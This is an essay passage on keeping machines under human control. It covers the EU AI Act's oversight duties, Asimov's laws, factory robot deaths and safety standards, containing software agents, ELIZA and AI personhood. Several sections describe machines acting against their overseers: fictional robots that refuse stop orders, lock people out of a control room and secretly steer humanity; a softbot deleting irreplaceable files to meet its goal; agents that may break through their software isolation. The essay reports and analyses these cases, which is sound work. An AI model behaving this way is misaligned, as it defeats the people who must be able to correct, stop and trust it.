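Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that score people's credit and programs that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

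- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

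The Act goes further than the FDA's draft because it requires the designer to make intervention possible instead of assuming that a competent person will manage it. It comes close to the third limit that Moor rejected. Where reviewers make more mistakes than the program, letting them override it could lead to deaths. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for such cases, and self-driving cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules.

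None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, people in Europe who are refused a loan by a program must rely mainly on Article 22.

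### When a signature is real control

A doctor's signature on a decision does not prove that the doctor made it. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can consider a patient's case in that time. A program had already compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payments for routine care.

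In Poland, job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Polish rights group Panoptykon they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks may have been accepting the program's results without checking them, but careful clerks would also have changed few results if the program was nearly always right.

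Requiring a second person's approval may not help either. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and told an Amsterdam court that at least two employees had to agree first. The court accepted this as enough human involvement in 2021, but in April 2023 the court of appeal found that the employees' part was hardly more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown that they were qualified to judge the cases. Similarly, under official European guidance on the GDPR, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

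When these conditions are met, a person has real control over the decision, but the result isn't necessarily better. Suppose a program is right about 92 of every 100 patients, roughly as the one in Leeds was. A doctor who approves every diagnosis also gets 92 right. A conscientious doctor who corrects four of the eight errors, but wrongly overrules the program for six other patients, gets 90 right. A third doctor who corrects the same four errors but wrongly overrules the program only once gets 95 right. The second and third doctors both exercise control, and a hospital can tell them apart only by checking the diagnoses later. If its doctors do worse than the program, as the second one does, Moor would advise the hospital to let the program decide.

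A court cannot do this calculation for sentences, because it has no agreed list of correct ones. It can still find out whether a judge has a view of his own by requiring him to write down a provisional sentence and his reasons before he sees the program's recommendation. The record would then show how often he changed his mind and in which direction. The convicted person would also have reasons from a person whose decision he could appeal. The drawback is that the judge still has to do nearly all the work, and the court may have bought the program to save that time.

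## Safety rules for robots, in fiction and in factories

Some rules for dealing with machines are for people to follow, such as the rule that a judge write down a provisional sentence before he sees a program's recommendation. The best-known rules for intelligent machines, by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, are for the machines themselves. He was still revising them in the 1980s, while engineers and governments drew up rules for real robots, which had begun to kill factory workers. Factory robots caused the simplest loss of control, in which nobody could stop the machine before it hurt someone, but Asimov's robots could also refuse to stop.

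### Asimov's laws and an old man's ladder

Asimov worked out three laws in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell and first stated them in the story "Runaround" (1942). In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) he added another that outranks them, which he called the zeroth law. In substance, they are:

- Zeroth law: a robot must not injure humanity, or let it come to harm by doing nothing.
- First law: a robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing, unless the zeroth law requires it.
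- Second law: a robot must obey people's orders, unless this would break a higher law.
- Third law: a robot must protect itself, unless this would break a higher law.

Suppose an old man with a weak heart orders his household robot to fetch a ladder so that he can clear his gutters. Humanity's survival is not at stake, so the zeroth law does not apply.

Under the first law, the robot has to decide whether fetching the ladder would harm the man. The chance of a serious fall might be one in a thousand. If any risk counts as harm, the robot must refuse, and it must also stop him from using the stairs. If small risks are acceptable, someone has to choose a cutoff, because the law doesn't specify one. Refusing could also harm him, since he may feel humiliated or borrow a worse ladder. Meanwhile, a neighbour is clearing his own gutters with nobody to hold the ladder. The ban on harmful inaction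 has no limit of distance or time, so the robot ought to leave to help him, then look for other people in danger.

The robot applies the second law only if it has decided that the ladder is safe enough. By now the man's daughter has ordered it to hide the ladder. The laws rank safety above obedience, but they give the owner's order no more weight than his daughter's or a stranger's.

Only the third law is clear here. If the robot offers to clear the gutters itself, the risk of damage to its arm is no reason to hold back. This is probably the best solution, but somebody had to think of it, because the laws did not produce it.

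*Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article that Roger Clarke (1993) completed in January 1994, finds the same problems throughout the stories. Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, read the stories as thought experiments in engineering. In one, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In another, a man tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than he is, bends the bar and ruins the controls. A murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serve it. Neither robot knows enough to foresee the poisoning, so a character complains that the first law covers only harm a robot knows about.

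### Ranks, weights and the robot that ran in circles

In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy has orders to fetch selenium from a place that is dangerous to it. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* describes how Speedy approaches, retreats to save itself, feels obliged to go back, and ends up circling. The laws as worded rank obedience above self-protection, so Speedy should instead walk in and be destroyed.

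Asimov explains that the laws act as forces of varying strength in the robot's brain. Suppose the weak order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 40 divided by its distance in metres. At 20 metres the push is only 2, so Speedy advances. At 5 metres it is 8, so Speedy retreats. At 10 metres the two forces are equal, and Speedy circles there. The two men in charge of the robot free it by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the much stronger first law.

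An engineer would therefore have to choose between ranking the laws strictly and weighting them. Under a strict ranking, a trivial order can destroy an expensive machine. Weights avoid that, but someone has to set them, and a person who knows only the wording of the laws can no longer predict what the robot will do. Asimov's later robots escape a deadlock by choosing at random, which makes them even less predictable.

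Clarke also considered people who might exploit the laws. Someone could force a robot to injure another person by threatening to kill himself if it refused. Designers could program a narrow definition of "human", perhaps by skin colour or accent, and the robot would then obey the first law while attacking everyone else. In "Little Lost Robot", officials remove the clause about inaction because their robots keep "rescuing" people from brief and fairly harmless radiation. A robot without that clause could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall.

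The most serious weakness for human control is that the first law overrides the second. A robot has to disobey an order to stop if it thinks stopping would endanger someone. In the story "Reason" a robot shuts people out of a control room because it can keep an energy beam steadier than they can. The zeroth law also lets robots disobey orders to prevent harm to humanity. As a character in *Robots and Empire* objects, people can point to an injured person but not to an injury to humanity. The robots adopt the law anyway, trusting their own judgement over anyone else's, and begin to steer people secretly.

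Clarke tried to write down every law the stories take for granted. His extended set adds a rule that no robot may act unless it is subject to the laws, a rule against helping to build a robot that is not subject to them, and rules about doing programmed duties and obeying senior robots. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain how robots behave.

That conclusion goes further than Clarke's evidence. Asimov needed the laws to fail for his plots, and he said that their ambiguity kept supplying him with stories. The stories show how such laws can go wrong, but not how often they would. In Clarke's examples the robot also has to interpret the rule, a point he could have made more of. A rule that leaves the robot nothing to interpret might do better. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) moves in this direction with three alternative laws. The first forbids people to deploy a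 robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

### "Do no harm" in a planning program

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, thought that part of the first law could be made exact. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) deals with "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands as a user would. In one example, a softbot told by its owner to reduce disk use below 90 per cent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has copied to tape. This is a small example of the misread goal that Minsky had described ten years earlier.

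They did not try to define harm. Instead, the owner lists conditions that the program must not spoil, each written as dont-disturb(*C*). A plan is a sequence of *n* actions. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world before the first action and *W*ⱼ the state after action *j*. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n*:

if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *W*ⱼ

If *C* contains a variable, such as *f* standing for any file, the test applies to each file separately. To protect his documents, the owner can define *C* as "*f* is on tape, or *f* is still a file on the disk".

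Suppose the disk is 94 per cent full and deleting a document called paper.tex would bring it down to 89 per cent. Deletion makes the second half of the condition false, so the plan breaks the constraint unless the document is on tape. The program then has four possible responses:

1. It can show that the harm had already happened before it started. That fails here, because the document still exists.
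2. If the action does harm only in certain circumstances, it can make sure those circumstances do not arise. That fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
3. It can make the rest of the condition true, by copying the document to tape before deleting it.
4. It can reject the action and look for another plan.

The softbot copies the document and then deletes it. If it has no tape and no other way to free space, it must refuse the order, just as Asimov's first law overrides his second. The check takes little computation because the program compares each effect of a new action with each part of each constraint. An action with three effects and a constraint with two parts need about six comparisons.

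A weaker constraint, restore(*C*), requires only that *C* be true again when the plan ends. A softbot may decompress old mail files to search them, for example, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. This constraint gives way if the owner's order requires otherwise, so Weld and Etzioni ranked safety first, orders second and tidiness third.

The constraint forbids only new damage. If a file that should be private is already readable when the softbot starts, the softbot need not fix it. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that no two such constraints can conflict, because a program that does nothing satisfies all of them. Asimov's ban on harmful inaction removes this safe option, and they had little hope of formalising the ban. They considered a softbot that also guarded people against their own mistakes, but thought users would find it extremely annoying. It could tidy up while someone was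 still working, or neglect its tasks and spend all its time checking for danger.

They stated openly what their method requires. The program must have complete and correct information about its world, nothing but the program may change that world, and every action must have exactly predictable effects. These assumptions remove the problem of prediction, which caused most of the trouble in Asimov's stories. The owner must also think of every condition worth protecting. In their other example, a robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. Its owner could have forbidden all three only if he had thought of them. Still, the method would have saved the documents, which the words "do no harm" would not have done.

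### How Robert Williams died

None of this work helped factory workers, whose robots could not represent a person, let alone an injury. Robert Williams worked for the Ford Motor Company in Michigan, where a division of Litton Systems had supplied an automated store for parts. Sullivan (1987) wrote in the state court of appeals' opinion, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, that Williams entered the third level of the store on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle, which moved parts through the store, struck him from behind and crushed him.

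Popular accounts differ. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* gives the date as 25 January and reports that Williams had climbed in to fetch parts by hand because the robot was slow, and that its arm hit him in the head. The court's version is more reliable, although the judges were summarising facts they had not tried themselves. The accounts agree on the main point, that the machine was not working properly and could still move when a man went in to deal with it.

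His family sued Litton. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports their claim that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people that it was near. A jury awarded them $10 million, and Litton settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him into the store while the lockout, which Litton had supplied, was off. In the state's supreme court, Levin (1989) rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* because the family had sued Litton for its own faults, and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. No court therefore decided whether Litton's account of the lockout was true. If it was, nobody had made sure that a safety device that could have saved Williams was on.

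### The man who called his robot Robby

Investigators left a much fuller record of a death at an American die-casting company on 21 July 1984. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, call it the first publicly documented robot death in the country, evidently not counting Williams. They worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency. The robot was a Unimate, one of a line that Joseph Engelberger had pioneered in the 1950s. Clarke reports that Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to Asimov's stories. The operator, a 34-year-old man with fifteen years' die-casting experience, had nicknamed his machine "Robby".

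The robot took a hot casting from one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it in a press once a minute. A safety rail ran around two sides of its working area, with a gate fitted with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. But NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 32-inch (81-centimetre) gap beside the gate and a 19-inch (48-centimetre) gap at the far end of the rail. The operator climbed the rail or walked through a gap, apparently to clear scrap metal with an air hose. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post.

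The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not finished its programmed movement. A colleague heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers failed to move the robot with its hand-held controller, and the director of manufacturing freed the man with a controller from another robot. He died five days later. The company had installed the post to block the arm if it went out of control.

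The investigators wrote that the main cause may have been the man's own behaviour. He had finished a week's training course three weeks earlier, and his colleagues had warned him not to go in. But they had also seen him inside before with the robot running, and the company had left openings wide enough to walk through. Stopping the robot for ten minutes to clean the floor would also have meant making about ten fewer castings. Even if the man's behaviour explains this accident, blaming him does not prevent another, and the agency's own advice dealt at length with the equipment.

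Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan. In the first, a repairman climbed a safety fence, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. This matches the death of Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in 1981. The second man climbed over a conveyor to remove a faulty part. The third restarted a robot before he was fully clear of it, and the fourth was still beside a welding robot when a colleague started it. Like the American, all four were trained and experienced, had gone in to fix a problem, and were struck from behind. The investigators admitted that five cases are few, but injury figures from Sweden show a similar pattern. Of 36 robot injuries there, 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up, which normally take up far less of a robot's time than production does.

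### Fences, interlocks and padlocks

NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert issued five months after the death, recommended safety measures for factories. Several of them apply directly to the die-casting plant.

| Recommendation | Situation on 21 July 1984 |
|---|---|
| A barrier with interlocked gates | Interlocked gate, but open gaps beside it |
| Sensors that stop the robot if someone crosses the barrier | None working |
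| No posts or walls where the robot can trap someone | A steel post within reach of its back end |
| A second worker present who can switch the robot off | Nobody could see him |
| Robot stopped, powered down or slowed before anyone enters | Robot running at normal speed |

Japan had already made many such measures compulsory. In 1983 the Ministry of Labour added rules on industrial robots to its ordinance on industrial safety and health. Employers had to put up a fence or take equivalent measures wherever a running robot could injure someone, and give special training to workers who programmed or inspected robots. For "teaching", in which a worker stands near the arm and leads it through the movements it will repeat, they had to set rules for the arm's speed, signals between workers and what to do if something went wrong. The worker, or someone watching him, also had to be able to stop the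 robot at once. For inspection and repair, employers normally had to switch the robot off and lock the starting switch or put a warning sign on it. The ministry exempted robots whose motors were all rated at 80 watts or less, since these could do little damage.

In the United States the robot industry wrote its own voluntary standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06-1986. A 1984 draft that Sanderson and colleagues cite based the choice of barrier on how dangerous the robot was. Ropes, chains and painted lines only warn people, so a more dangerous robot might need a chain-link fence six feet high with an interlocked gate. The standard divided responsibility between those who make, install and use robots, which would have been relevant to Litton and Ford. In 1987 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, issued guidelines that drew on the standard. They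 described how robot accidents happen and which safeguards OSHA staff should look for, but created no new legal duties.

The documents relied on much the same measures, each of which makes up for a weakness in another. A fence keeps people out during production, and its interlock stops the robot if someone opens the gate. An emergency stop lets someone outside the fence intervene if a person is trapped inside. But the programmer often has to stand within reach of a moving arm, so the robot must move slowly. The usual limit became 250 millimetres a second. If the programmer takes half a second to react, an arm at that speed moves 12.5 centimetres, compared with 1 metre at 2 metres a second.

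Repair requires the strictest measure, a lockout. The worker cuts the power, fastens the switch with his own padlock, and keeps the key with him while he is inside. This prevents a colleague from starting the machine without knowing he is there, as happened in the fourth Japanese case. A warning sign gives less protection because someone can ignore it.

### Calculating a safe distance

Some robots have no complete fence because people must often load parts. A light curtain, a row of beams across the opening, can stop the robot when someone breaks a beam, but only if the person is still far enough away. ISO 13855, an international standard on where to place such devices, gives the minimum distance in its 2010 edition as:

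*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *S* is the distance from the sensor to the danger, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the time from when the person triggers the sensor until the machine stops. *C*, the intrusion allowance, is how far part of the person's body can get past the sensor before it reacts. At an approach speed of 1.6 metres a second and a stopping time of half a second, *S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + *C* = 0.8 metres plus *C*.

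The allowance can be larger than the rest of the sum. If the beams are close enough together to detect a fingertip, *C* is zero and 0.8 metres is enough. A scanner at floor level detects only feet, and a person can lean and reach far ahead of his feet, so the standard sets *C* at 1.2 metres. The scanner's field must therefore begin 2 metres from the danger.

The basic idea was older than robot standards. OSHA's rule for mechanical presses already multiplied the stopping time by a hand speed of 63 inches a second, the same 1.6 metres a second. But the calculation works only if its figures are accurate. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time to 0.8 seconds, the person covers 1.28 metres before the robot stops, and a curtain at 0.8 metres is almost half a metre too close, so someone has to keep measuring *T*. The calculated distance is also too short for a person who runs.

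Asimov's rules required a robot to recognise a person, predict an injury and choose not to cause it. Factory rules were written for a robot that understood nothing and would keep moving whatever stood in the way, so they governed the layout of the building and the habits of the workforce. An inspector can measure a fence and time how long the robot takes to stop without asking what "harm" means, and the result holds for any program the robot might run. Rules can therefore reliably constrain a robot if people are willing to keep away from it, and Clarke was wrong if he meant that they never can.

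People can't stay out of a robot's working area entirely, because machines break down. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed Japanese accidents to reconsider the ordinance, almost thirty years after the government added its robot provisions. They found that the most common cause was still people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. Automation had left people the irregular work, as it had with Bainbridge's operators, and in factories they did that work inside the robot's fence.

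### Robots without fences

Many newer robots are designed to work beside people, handing them parts or holding a piece while they fasten it. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It now incorporates guidance on shared workspaces that had been in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, since 2016. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". This matters in practice because an arm that can safely bump into people is no longer safe when it holds a knife. The company that sets up the work therefore has to assess the arm, the tool, the part and the task together. The revision also details the requirements for safety-related controls and adds some on cybersecurity, because an intruder could remove a protection by changing a speed limit.

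One way for people and robots to share space is to monitor the distance between them continuously, but the formula then has to include the robot's movement. Suppose the robot moves towards a person at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly for another 0.4. In that time the person, moving at 1.6 metres a second, covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 while braking, so the two need at least 1.1 metres between them, plus allowances for intrusion and measurement error. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot stops in 0.3 seconds, and the minimum falls to 0.58 metres before the same allowances. The robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches instead of stopping every time.

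Another way is to allow contact but limit its force. The 2016 specification sets limits for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) for steady pressure on the chest. The robot that killed the die-caster had no such limit. NIOSH's investigators suggested software that would reverse a robot when it met an obstruction, and one American manufacturer had already developed it.

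These robots detect more than the Unimate did, but they still don't have to understand harm. People have already translated harm into limits on distance, speed and force. This works because an arm can injure someone only by touching them, trapping them or dropping something on them.

### What a fence cannot do for a software agent

Some of the factory measures have counterparts for software agents, the successors of Weld and Etzioni's softbot. Isolating an agent from other computers resembles putting a fence around a robot, and withdrawing its passwords before anyone changes the system resembles a lockout. A company can also limit the agent's speed. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and stop an agent that is deleting files, he loses 30,000 files at a thousand a second, but only 30 at one a second.

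These safeguards are weaker for AI agents than for factory robots. An engineer can work out how far a robot can reach from the length of its arm, which is fixed. An agent's reach depends on passwords, network connections and faults in other people's software, and it may find more of these as it works. The fence around an agent is also software, and the agent may be able to get through it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

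Stopping an agent also achieves less than stopping a robot. A robot does no further harm once it has stopped and released its victim, but a stopped agent may already have sent a confidential letter or left a program running on another machine. A company can keep people away from a robot that welds car bodies, but it cannot keep an agent away from everything it might damage, because an agent that manages someone's files must be able to change them. Standards also cannot limit file deletion the way they limit a robot's force, because the same command is harmless for one file and disastrous for another.

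For actions inside the fence, somebody still has to specify what the agent must not spoil, as Weld and Etzioni proposed. Their assumptions hold even less well there than on a single disk in 1994, because other people and agents change the same files while the agent works, and it rarely knows the full state of the system. A company can still apply the constraint to the few losses it most wants to prevent, such as the deletion of files with no backup. The constraint works better if a separate program checks for a backup and blocks the command when there is none, since the agent then has nothing to interpret.

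## Rules for machines that talk like people

People may trust a program because of how it talks and let it make judgments for them. Fences and stopping distances, which protect people from a robot's strength, do not prevent this. Joseph Weizenbaum worried about such trust after he wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s designers were arguing over whether a program should talk like a person, and a few lawyers and a theologian were asking what people would owe a machine that really resembled them. The second question also concerns control, because people who have duties towards a machine may not be free to switch it off.

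### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a program that searches whatever the user types for keywords. Each keyword has one or more templates that split a sentence into parts, and each template has stock phrases for putting some of the parts back together. One of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program finds the keyword "you" and tries the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This gives four parts:

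1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

The program drops the first part of the user's sentence, puts the third part in place of the 3 in the stock phrase WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb, even an invented one, because it has no record of what "hate" means. If the user had left out the last word, the template would not have fitted and the program would have tried another.

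Many sentences contain several keywords, so Weizenbaum ranked the keywords. He had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually mean someone specific, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", and the program prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something it stored earlier. In his sample conversation, a woman types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program produced this seemingly perceptive question just by adding a stock opening to her earlier sentence about the boyfriend, which it had stored.

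The keywords and phrases were in a script, separate from the program. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, encouraging patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, and so supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

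### Why the trust alarmed him

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that the program's fame has hidden this purpose. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposes experiments, such as making the program's replies gradually worse to find out when users stop believing in it. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline from Weizenbaum's archives about people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Weizenbaum never carried out these experiments, though researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study conversation.

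ELIZA's original code was missing for more than 50 years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team found it in the archives and got it running again on an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer.

As early as 1966, Weizenbaum warned that a program which seems to understand may also seem to have judgement worth trusting. People were then increasingly basing important decisions on computer output. His best-known example, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months but asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations with the program, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted by Korducki on the History Channel's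 website).

That conclusion goes beyond the anecdote. People want privacy when they write in a diary without believing that the paper understands them, and the secretary may have felt the same about the typewriter. Some people who tried the program were very hard to convince that it was not human, which is better evidence, although Weizenbaum did not count them. His explanations did little to change the program's reputation. In 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) still introduced him to readers of MIT's student newspaper as the inventor of the first "psychiatric" program.

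### Colby's case for computer therapy

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist, had advised Weizenbaum on SLIP, the programming tools Weizenbaum used for ELIZA, and thought that a conversation program could treat patients. In 1966 he and two colleagues described one in the Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease and argued that it could help mental hospitals that were short of therapists. They expected a computer to handle several hundred patients an hour. Therapists would help design and run the system, and would no longer be limited to one patient at a time. Colby and his colleagues acknowledged that the program was not ready for clinical use.

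Weizenbaum objected that a therapist helps by coming to understand the patient's experience, which a program could not do. But the patients Colby had in mind would often have gone untreated otherwise. A program that helps a little is better than nothing for someone on a waiting list, but it could leave patients worse off if a hospital uses it as a reason not to hire therapists.

Colby still held this view in the 1980s, when he and his son Peter developed a program called Overcoming Depression. He said that a computer did not burn out, look down on patients or try to have sex with them. The first trials of computer therapy gave mixed results. Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Computer-Administered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, randomly assigned 36 people to a different program, a human therapist or a waiting list. The two treated groups improved about equally, and more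 than the waiting list, though groups of twelve are too small to rule out an important difference between the treatments. In a 1993 trial of Colby's own program with 22 hospital patients, those who saw a human therapist improved more.

Stronger evidence came in 2025, when Heinz and colleagues reported in NEJM AI on a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot based on a language model, with 210 adults. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points in four weeks for those who used Therabot, compared with 2.6 points for those on a waiting list. This supports Colby's argument about shortages, but it does not show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist, because no group in the trial saw one. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety.

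### What children and programmers told Turkle

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, spent about six years studying what computers meant to people. For *The Second Self* (1984) she interviewed more than 200 children and 200 adults, and watched them in schools, homes, computer clubs and laboratories. In one scene, a seven-year-old loses at noughts and crosses to Merlin, an electronic toy, and throws it into the sand because he thinks it cheated. Two other boys tell him that Merlin cannot know whether it cheats. A six-year-old girl points out that knowing is part of cheating.

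The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether something is alive by whether it moves on its own. The children Turkle studied argued instead about what the toy knew, felt or intended. Some adults she studied described their own minds as programs, while others responded to the computer by insisting that feelings were what made people human.

Turkle's observations of ELIZA's users complicate Weizenbaum's account. Some knew how the program worked and protected the illusion by avoiding questions that would produce nonsense and phrasing their sentences so that the replies would seem lifelike. They were attached to the conversation even though they were not deluded.

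Her method revealed such attitudes well but gave little indication of how common they were. She chose many of her subjects because they were deeply involved with computers, and she had no comparison group, so her book cannot show that computers caused people to think of themselves as machines.

### Shneiderman's advice against "I"

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought that designers should not encourage the illusion that a computer is a person. In *Designing the User Interface* (1987), he argued that human-like wording misleads people about what a computer can do, makes some of them anxious, and makes it less clear who is responsible. He advised designers to replace messages like "I will begin the lesson when you press RETURN" with "To begin the lesson, press RETURN". By this rule, ELIZA should never have printed "I am sorry to hear you are depressed",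 because the message implied a feeling the program did not have.

He relied partly on an experiment by Quintanar and colleagues (1982) with 26 college students. One version of a teaching program greeted them by name and told them how nice it was to meet them, while the other told them which key to press. The students rated the friendly version as less honest and felt less responsible for their performance. They also spent longer on it and scored better on the quiz, perhaps because of the extra time.

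In 1985 two of Shneiderman's students, Lori Gay and Diane Lindwarm, tested 36 schoolchildren with three versions of a lesson. One introduced itself as "I", one addressed the child as "you", and one used neither word. The children's scores did not differ significantly. Seven changed their minds about whether computers were hard to use. The two who now found them easier had used the "you" version, and the five who now found them harder had used one of the other two. Seven children are far too few to support a general rule, and Shneiderman called for further study.

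The experiments therefore only weakly supported his advice. His argument about responsibility is more convincing. A machine that says "I have rejected your application" instead of "The bank has rejected your application" hides the fact that the bank chose the rule, which makes it less clear to the customer where to complain.

Supporters of human-like design argued that it helps users predict what a program will do. In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that people may find it convenient to treat a complex system "as if it had beliefs and desires" (quoted in Harris 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*). A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" can predict the program's next move without knowing how it works. Brenda Laurel, a designer with a background in theatre, argued in 1990 that a consistent character makes such predictions easy. This works only if the character matches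 the program. Users who infer from ELIZA's sympathetic tone that it remembers their troubles will predict its replies wrongly.

Removing the word "I" may also achieve less than Shneiderman hoped. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) reported that people rated a computer they had worked with more favourably when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did. The participants were apparently being polite to the computer, though they knew it was a machine and it did not claim otherwise.

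### LaChat's experiment on a person

Shneiderman wrote about programs that only seemed to be people. In 1986 Michael LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, an article for AI Magazine, considered a machine that actually was one. LaChat taught at the Methodist Theological School in Ohio. He complained that researchers who discussed ethics considered what AI might do to society but not what an experiment might do to the AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

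1. A machine could in principle be a person. Nobody has evidence of thought without a brain, and other hardware that did the same job as the brain might support thought too.
2. The Turing Test could show when this had happened. In the test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.
3. Building such a machine is therefore an experiment on a person, and since the Nazi atrocities codes of medical ethics have put the subject's welfare before the benefit to society.
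4. The experiment cannot count as treatment, because no patient exists before it starts. The strict rules for experiments that do not benefit the subject therefore apply.
5. Nobody can show that the risks to the machine would be acceptable, so building it is "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless something outweighs the objection.

Parents also create people without asking them. LaChat answered that humanity needs children to survive, whereas AI is a luxury, and that long experience has taught people how to protect an unborn child. Nobody has such experience with machines. He allowed one exception, saying the experiment might be legitimate if the builders could guarantee everything a sound birth requires.

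But the builders would have trouble obtaining that guarantee. The only way to learn whether a machine can feel pain might be to build one and hurt it, which is the experiment they need the guarantee to justify. LaChat also suspected that consciousness might appear unexpectedly in a complex system, when it was too late for a decision.

The weakest step is the second, because ELIZA had already convinced some users with a list of stock phrases. LaChat knew the result would depend heavily on the interrogator, and asked how long the test should last and whether the interrogator should be an expert. A simpler test, which Harris describes and the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1960, has the same weakness. Scriven would teach a robot English, teach it not to lie and then ask it whether it was a person. A robot that had learned how people answer this question might say yes without lying,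 since it could be repeating a sentence it did not understand.

The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A doctor harms a patient by leaving him worse off than he would have been, but the machine would not have existed without the experiment. LaChat replied with the complaint of Frankenstein's monster that his maker should never have created him. This argument is persuasive for a machine whose life would be mostly suffering, but less so for one whose life would be limited but pleasant.

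LaChat then went through the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to see which rights a machine could claim if it were a person. The ban on slavery would rule out the usual purpose of a robot, and he noted that Asimov's second law, which requires obedience, conflicts with that ban. Freedom of movement might entitle the machine to legs. He compared a robot built for a single task to a baby engineered without arms to make it a great footballer.

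### From product to agent

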